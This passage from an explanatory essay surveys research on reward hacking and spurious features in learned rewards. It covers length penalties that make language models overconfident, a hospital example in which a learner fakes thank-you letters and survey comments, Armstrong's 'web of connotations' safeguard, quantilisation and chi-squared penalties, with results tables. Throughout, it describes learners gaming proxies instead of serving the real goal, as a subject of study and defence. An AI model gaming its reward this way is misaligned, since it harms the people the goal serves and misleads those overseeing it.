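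These results are useful, but it is doubtful that the method separates causes from side features. The second predictor strips the "other" list of anything that helps predict people's choices. If people tend to choose longer answers, length helps predict their choices, so training pushes length out of the list that was meant to hold it. Because the model must still be able to rebuild the original numbers, training favours putting length in the causal list instead.

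The same difficulty arises with the hospital's letters. They make the estimate of G more accurate, so training a model to predict the doctors' choices favours keeping them. The penalty on information would remove the letters only if it outweighed the improvement in prediction. CausalRM therefore seems best suited to removing features that predict choices weakly or not at all. This could explain its lower sensitivity to length, but a strong spurious correlation would probably survive.

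### A penalty for long answers

When designers do know the name of a misleading feature, they can subtract something from the reward for it. Lamparth and colleagues tried this with length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against a publicly available reward model, using

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They trained four models each at λ = 0, 4 and 8. They then tested them on multiple-choice questions and on open factual questions, where a model has to produce the answer itself. They also asked how confident the models were.

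| | No penalty (λ = 0) | Largest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct on open questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers, but the models also became more confident while getting more open-ended questions wrong, and their confidence became a worse guide to whether they were right. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have thought the penalty had worked. Models trained without the penalty stayed about as confident and accurate as they had been before training, so the penalty caused the damage, not training in general.

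Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*, in which correcting one bias makes the learner exploit another. They suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, since phrases like "I'm not certain, but" take up words. This explains the extra confidence better than it explains the errors, which may have increased because the models wrote less before committing to an answer. The experiment shows that the penalty caused both changes, but not that one led to the other. It also used only one small model.

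The hospital's reward shows how a penalty can redirect effort. With survey comments in the files, the reward is (M + S + T)/4. The learner again has 12 units of effort per patient, and improving G by 1 takes 4 units. Making the letter warmer by 1 takes 1 unit, and making the survey comments warmer by 1 takes 1.5. The hospital notices the fake letters and subtracts S/4 from the reward:

| How the learner spends its effort | Reward before the correction | Reward after it |
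|---|---|---|
| All on the patient | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| All on the letter | 3 | 0 |
| All on the survey comments | 2 | 2 |

After the correction, the learner no longer gets credit for warm letters. This also lowers the reward for treating the patient, because patients who are better off write warmer letters. Faking survey comments earns the same reward as before, but that is now more than treatment earns. The learner therefore switches from writing letters to faking survey comments, and the patient is no better off.

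### Why a fixed test cannot find the displaced bias

The hospital could check its corrected reward on old files and find that it no longer depended on letters. That finding would be true, but it would not show what the learner would do next.

Lamparth and colleagues construct an example to prove that no fixed test can settle the question. We can describe it using length, confidence and quality as the features. The learned reward is the sum of all three, and the correction removes length from it. The three features are uncorrelated across the test answers. The example then combines the original and corrected rewards, and the same test answers, with four different starting models, in whose own answers length correlates with the other features.

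If each feature of a starting model's answers follows a bell curve with variance 1, training shifts the average of a feature according to its correlations with whatever the reward pays for. Taking length out of the reward therefore changes the result of training by

change in confidence = −(correlation between length and confidence) / β

change in quality = −(correlation between length and quality) / β

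where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With β = 1, the four starting models could give these results:

| Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | The correction works |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Quality rises, but another bias shifts |
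| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Any score on the test set depends only on the test answers and the two rewards. Those are the same in all four rows, so the score is too, even though the correction helps in two rows and hurts in the other two.

Confidence falls in the third row, but it rose in the experiment. In the proof, any change in another side feature is substitution, whether the feature increases or decreases. If the correlation were −0.5 instead of 0.5, confidence would rise and the argument would be the same.

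The proof only works if the test answers differ from what the starting model would write. If the test answers came from that model, testers who knew β could estimate the result of training by giving more weight to answers with a higher reward. This estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model hardly ever gives, because the test set contains very few of them.

### Testing the trained model

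An alternative is to train one model with the correction and one without, and compare what they write. Lamparth and colleagues prove that measuring the change in true quality and the change in every side feature except the corrected one is enough to tell the outcomes apart. The proof is easy because they define the outcomes by those same two measurements. Making the measurements is harder, since somebody has to judge true quality and decide which side features to check. They recommend checking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and using starting models from at least two different families. A full training run isn't always necessary, because picking the highest-scoring of several answers already optimises for the reward to some extent.

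They used that shortcut to re-examine published corrections for length on five reward models. One correction estimates how reward tends to rise with length and subtracts that trend. On general questions, it reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But this figure pools answers to different questions. Among answers to the same question, four of the five corrected models tended to score shorter answers higher, and in three of them this tendency was stronger than the original link with length. On school mathematics problems, all five tended to score longer answers higher. The chosen answers got better in some tests and worse in others, and accuracy in mathematics fell by 3.6 points in one case.

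Whether a correction helps can depend on the data designers use to calculate it. In one simulation, a correction calculated from one dataset raised true quality by 0.14. A correction calculated the same way from another dataset lowered true quality by 0.10, because the link between reward and the side feature had the opposite sign in that dataset.

Lamparth and colleagues then looked at 30 published works on correcting such biases in language models, and found none that reported enough to show that its correction had worked without side effects:

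| Evidence | Number of works |
|---|---|
| True quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose in the trained model, but the work did not track the other side features needed | 12 |
| No measurement of the change in true quality in the trained model | 13 |

For two of the first five works, the evidence of a fall comes from the re-examination by Lamparth and colleagues. One of those two corrections still improved quality on four of the five reward models. The corrections in the other 25 works may have succeeded, since a missing measurement is not evidence of failure. But none of the 30 works measured confidence in the trained model, and that confidence changed when Lamparth and colleagues penalised length.

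It is also hard to predict which bias will appear next. Eight language models gave 14,375 answers to people who had described a personal conflict in which other readers thought they were at fault. The answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. This suggests that penalising length might make a model more sycophantic, but in the training experiment the penalty had no statistically significant effect on sycophancy.

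### When the feature carries real information

A complete answer often has to be longer than an incomplete one, so a reward that ignores length may lose useful information. The hospital's letters also carry information.

To account for this, Lamparth and colleagues define a feature as spurious if it adds no information about true quality once we know the question and all the other features. By this definition, the hospital's letters are not spurious unless the scan is perfect. A learner could still fake them, so the definition misses some features that designers have good reason to worry about. Lamparth and colleagues accept this because the comparisons don't contain the causal facts that would allow a stricter definition.

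The strength of the objection depends on what the reward is for. The hospital should keep the letters if it only wants to know which past patients did best. But if it will train a learner that can write letters itself, keeping them would preserve very little information and reward the learner for faking more.

Length is harder to correct for, because a model can lengthen an answer with either padding or useful content. A length penalty can lower quality because it is too strong, in which case a weaker one would help. It can also lower quality because it removes useful content, and then adjusting its strength will usually not help. Developers can distinguish these cases by training with penalties of several strengths and measuring quality each time.

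Removing a misleading feature loses less accuracy when the goal is measured better. If the noise in the hospital's scan had a variance of 0.1 instead of 1, leaving out the letters would raise the average squared error only from 0.083 to 0.091, rather than from 0.333 to 0.5.

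## Can side features be used as a safeguard instead?

Armstrong proposes making a learner preserve side features, whereas penalties, ties and deletions are all meant to make it ignore them. In his example, a surgical AI may raise its score by any method, as long as its patients afterwards resemble those of successful surgeons, with about as many alive, paying tax and complaining about pain. He calls this pattern the "web of connotations" around a successful operation.

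### Acid, laser and the usual pattern

We can set out the argument in four steps:

1. In past operations, high scores came with a typical pattern of other features.
2. Some of those features are things people want, or depend on things people want, even if the AI cannot tell which.
3. A plan that raises the score but destroys the pattern has therefore probably destroyed something people want.
4. So the AI should look for plans that raise the score and leave the pattern roughly as it was.

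Acid fails this test. Laser surgery passes, although it is just as new, because the test is based on patients' outcomes rather than the instrument used.

The AI could apply the test by maximising

score − λ × (distance from the usual pattern)

where λ sets the strength of the constraint. Suppose the scalpel scores 80, the laser 95 and acid 100, and their distances from the pattern are 0, 2 and 60. The AI then chooses the laser for any λ between about 0.09 and 7.5. Below that range it chooses acid. Above it, the AI goes back to imitating surgeons with scalpels, as Armstrong concedes. The range is wide only because acid changes almost everything about a patient. If the dangerous option were a drug with a score of 100 and a distance of 4, λ would have to lie between 2.5 and 7.5.

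### Pain on purpose

The AI preserves the bad parts of the pattern along with the good ones. If the laser hurts less than a scalpel, fewer patients will complain, so the AI causes some extra pain to bring complaints back up. For the same reason, it keeps dementia, thanks and tax returns at their usual rates.

A surgeon who hurt patients to keep the statistics normal would lose their licence, so nobody could use the proposal in this form. But this kind of harm has a limit. Unlike a learner whose reward increases with every thank-you letter, an AI that preserves a pattern gains nothing by exceeding the usual number, because too many letters are also a deviation.

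Armstrong suggests fixing this by asking people which features the AI may ignore or reduce. People could also describe imaginary operations that are better than any on record, with no cancer, no pain, a quick discharge and a low cost. The AI could then pursue those features too, until the other features that usually accompany them began to disappear. For example, freedom from pain usually goes with other signs of a good life. Those signs would vanish if the AI kept a patient drugged and cheerful all day, so the AI would stop before that point.

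He adds that the AI should start with small changes and get feedback on them, and that it should not take people's approval at face value. An AI that is very good at finding options may also describe them too attractively, even if it doesn't intend to.

### A side effect nobody mentioned

Suppose the laser can damage patients' sense of taste, and nobody thought to tell the AI that taste matters. If the follow-up records include taste, the AI will try to preserve it anyway. This is an advantage over penalising or deleting features, which requires someone to name the misleading ones. With this safeguard, people have to name only the features the AI may change. If they forget one, such as scars, the AI will keep giving patients the usual scars, which is bad but no worse than before.

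The protection is weaker when the records leave out what matters. Suppose the laser leaves patients exhausted and nobody records exhaustion. Exhausted people work less and pay less tax, so the pattern would still change, and the AI would have a reason to avoid the laser. But the AI could also make the pattern look normal by prodding patients to file their returns, which would bring tax payments back up but leave the patients exhausted.

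The pattern is also a proxy, so it is vulnerable to causal Goodhart. It protects unrecorded things only through features the AI cannot easily set by other means. Asking for permissions can also weaken it. If people had told the AI to ignore taxes because they are unrelated to health, even an AI that never prodded anyone would have missed the exhaustion.

### Picking at random from the best

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different safeguard called *quantilisation*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system tasked with making money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. A quantiliser ranks ordinary actions by their expected score and picks at random from the top fraction, q, instead of looking for the best possible action. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) formally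 defines that fraction by how probable the actions were to begin with, not by how many there are.

A quantiliser makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. Suppose the score is the number of thank-you letters, and the 2% of surgeons who beg for letters get the most. An AI that maximises the score will always beg. A quantiliser with q = 10% will beg 2/10 = 20% of the time, but one with q = 2% will also always beg. Quantilisation therefore works best against bad habits that are rare among ordinary surgeons. It completely rules out acid, which no surgeon uses, but it also rules out the laser for the same reason.

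Armstrong objects that we have no way to know what q should be. People would have to guess how far the AI can push the proxy before it does harm, and how modest its target must be to avoid that. His own proposal has a similar problem with λ. But people can probably judge whether a feature may change more easily than they can judge what fraction of a ranking is safe.

### A penalty with a guarantee

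Under some conditions, we can calculate the strength of the constraint. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a *reference policy*, such as the way human surgeons normally behave. The paper calls a reward an *r-correlated proxy* if it has a positive correlation r with the goal across the situations and actions that occur under that policy. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy that optimises the proxy achieves less of the goal than the reference policy.

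By this definition, a hospital that makes everyone sign a thank-you card has hacked its reward if the cards take time away from surgery and it cures fewer patients, but not if it cures as many as before.

To prevent reward hacking, the learner maximises

average proxy − λ√χ², where λ = σ√(1 − r²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy, and the chi-squared divergence χ² measures how much the mix of cases has changed. To compute χ², we square the change in each kind of case's share, divide by the old share, and add up the results. In tasks with many steps, each share is how often the learner is in a given situation and takes a given action. The penalty weakens as the proxy improves, since √(1 − r²) falls from 0.8 when r is 0.6 to 0.44 when r is 0.9.

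The guarantee, with both gains in standard deviations under the reference policy, is

gain in goal ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

This is because the proxy equals r times the goal plus a remainder that does not correlate with the goal under the reference policy. The remainder has variance 1 − r² and contains everything spurious in the proxy. Changing the mix of cases can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²). If the proxy's average rises by more than that, some of the rise must come from the goal.

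Take the earlier hospital, where 40 of the 50 cured patients gave thanks and 10 of the 50 others did, which makes r = 0.6. The learner's reward is the number of patients who give thanks:

| Plan | Thanks | Cures | Gain in thanks (standard deviations) | Penalty | Guaranteed minimum change in cures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards for everyone | 100 | 50 | 1.00 | 1.17 | −14 |
| Better surgery | 68 | 80 | 0.36 | 0.48 | −10 |
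| Better surgery and cards for everyone | 100 | 80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | +17 |

The learner is rewarded only for thanks, but it rejects the plan that produces only thanks. Patients who gave thanks without being cured used to be rare, at 10 in 100. Cards alone would raise that to 50, which makes the penalty too large. If the hospital also cures more people, the number rises only to 20, and the plan is worthwhile despite the penalty.

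But the learner also rejects better surgery without the cards, even though the surgery would cure 30 more people. In standard deviations, better surgery raises thanks by only r times as much as it raises cures. The rise in thanks exceeds the penalty only if r is greater than √(1 − r²), which means above about 0.71. So the learner keeps to the reference policy unless it can also hand out cards, much as Armstrong's AI performs laser surgery and then asks for thanks.

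The same formula can supply Armstrong's missing fraction, q, when each decision stands alone. For a quantiliser, χ² = 1/q − 1. If the proxy follows a bell curve and r is 0.9, the guaranteed gain is 0.40 standard deviations at q = 50%, 0.59 at 20%, 0.18 at 5% and none at 1%. The best fraction is therefore around 20%, but finding it requires knowing r.

### Does the correlation have to be causal?

The proof uses only the correlation under the reference policy, so it holds whether thanks cause cures, cures cause thanks, or good health causes both. A spurious correlation can therefore support a guarantee about the learner's actions, as long as the learner stays close to the cases in which the correlation was measured.

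The theorem also requires the goal to be a fixed function of the situation and action, so two cases with the same description must be equally good. The table above meets this condition because it separates cured patients from the others.

Suppose the hospital records only whether patients gave thanks. Giving everyone a card then raises the share who gave thanks from 50% to 100% and lowers the share who didn't to zero, so χ² = 1. The gain in thanks is 1 and the penalty is 0.8, so the formula gives a minimum of 17 extra cures, but the true number is zero. The formula would be right only if people who sign a card recovered as often as people who gave thanks unprompted, which is the causal assumption we hoped to avoid.

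The guarantee therefore doesn't require knowing which parts of the description cause a case to be good, as long as the description determines how good each case is. If it leaves out something important, the guarantee can be false.

The theorem also covers only cases that occur under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge this limit for any action that the reference policy never takes, so if surgeons never use lasers, the theorem cannot show that lasers are an improvement. They partly get around this by proving the same result for situations alone, provided that neither the proxy nor the goal depends on the action. A hospital could then ignore the instrument and compare patients after surgery, when laser patients would look like ordinary successful patients and dissolved ones would not. This is very close to Armstrong's proposal, except that r now determines the strength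 of the constraint.

### Traffic, insulin and tomatoes

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on five tasks. In one, a few self-driving cars shared a simulated road with human drivers. The goal was short journeys, and the proxy was average speed. Higher average speed goes with shorter journeys when people drive normally, but a learner that maximised speed blocked the slip roads. Traffic on the motorway then flowed freely while cars on the slip roads waited indefinitely.

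The table gives the median true score over five runs, where higher is better:

| Task and flaw in the proxy | Reference policy | No penalty | Usual penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: rewards speed (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic: omits political cost | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes: rewards cheap treatment (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
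| Language model: small reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes: rewards standing where they all look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every learner did worse than the reference policy. The usual penalty compares what the learner does in each situation with what the reference policy would do. It failed in the diabetes task because giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in behaviour that eventually pushes blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The chi-squared penalty also takes into account the resulting blood sugar levels.

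The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which only lightly penalises behaviour that is rare under the reference policy. If a learner always does something that the reference policy does once in a million cases, this divergence is only 13.8, whereas √χ² is about 1,000.

These results show that a suitable penalty exists, but not that designers could find it. The table gives each method's result at the penalty strength with the best true score, and designers who could measure that score would have little need for a proxy.

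### Preparing for the worst goal

Many different goals could have the same correlation with a proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the learner to do as well as possible under the worst of them. For a given policy, they calculate the lowest possible gain in the goal:

r × (gain in proxy) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (gain in proxy)²)

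This improves on the earlier guarantee because it doesn't penalise the part of the shift that the gain in the proxy already accounts for. The minimum change in cures is now −12 for cards alone, −8 for better surgery alone and +30, the true gain, for both. The learner would still reject better surgery without the cards.

They compared their method with the chi-squared penalty on the same five tasks. The worst-case columns are in standard deviations, with the reference policy at zero:

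| Task | True score: reference | True score: chi-squared | True score: worst-case method | Worst case: chi-squared | Worst case: worst-case method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Diabetes (true scores in thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.0 | 9.1 | 8.2 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
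| Language model | 16.0 | 16.5 | 16.3 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The new method greatly improved the worst-case score in four of the five tasks, but that score was still below zero in all five, so the method never guaranteed an improvement on the reference policy. It also had a lower true score than the chi-squared penalty in three tasks. Worst-case figures can be in the millions because the worst goal can assign enormous losses to cases that rarely occurred under the reference policy. Few designers would have such a goal, so the improvement in the worst case may matter less than it appears.

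In the pandemic task, the learner with the chi-squared penalty did worse than the reference policy, which counts as reward hacking. Part of the problem may be that designers cannot calculate χ² exactly in large tasks, so they train a second network to estimate how unusual each case is. Liu and colleagues found that this network was undertrained. When they trained it for longer, the score rose to −11.1, better than the reference policy's. The guarantee does not cover cases that the reference policy never reaches. In the traffic task, longer training roughly halved the time the learner spent in such cases, from 0.038% to 0.018%.

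Another version of the method assumes that the goal is a weighted sum of known features. This rules out the strangest goals, and the worst case rose above zero, to 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. But the figures fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when Liu and colleagues tested it with the features of the true goal, some of which had been missing from training. As with Armstrong's proposal, the protection was weaker for features that nobody had included.

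Both methods also need a value for r, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose one. In traffic, they trained the worst-case method with nine values of r from 0.1 to 0.9, and only 0.3 and 0.4 gave a better true score than the reference policy.

One solution the paper suggests is to estimate r by measuring the goal in a sample of ordinary cases. If the hospital followed up 100 patients and found a correlation of 0.6 between thanks and cures, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.46 to 0.71. A cautious hospital would use the lower end, 0.46, which reduces the guaranteed gain from better surgery and cards from 30 extra cures to 23.
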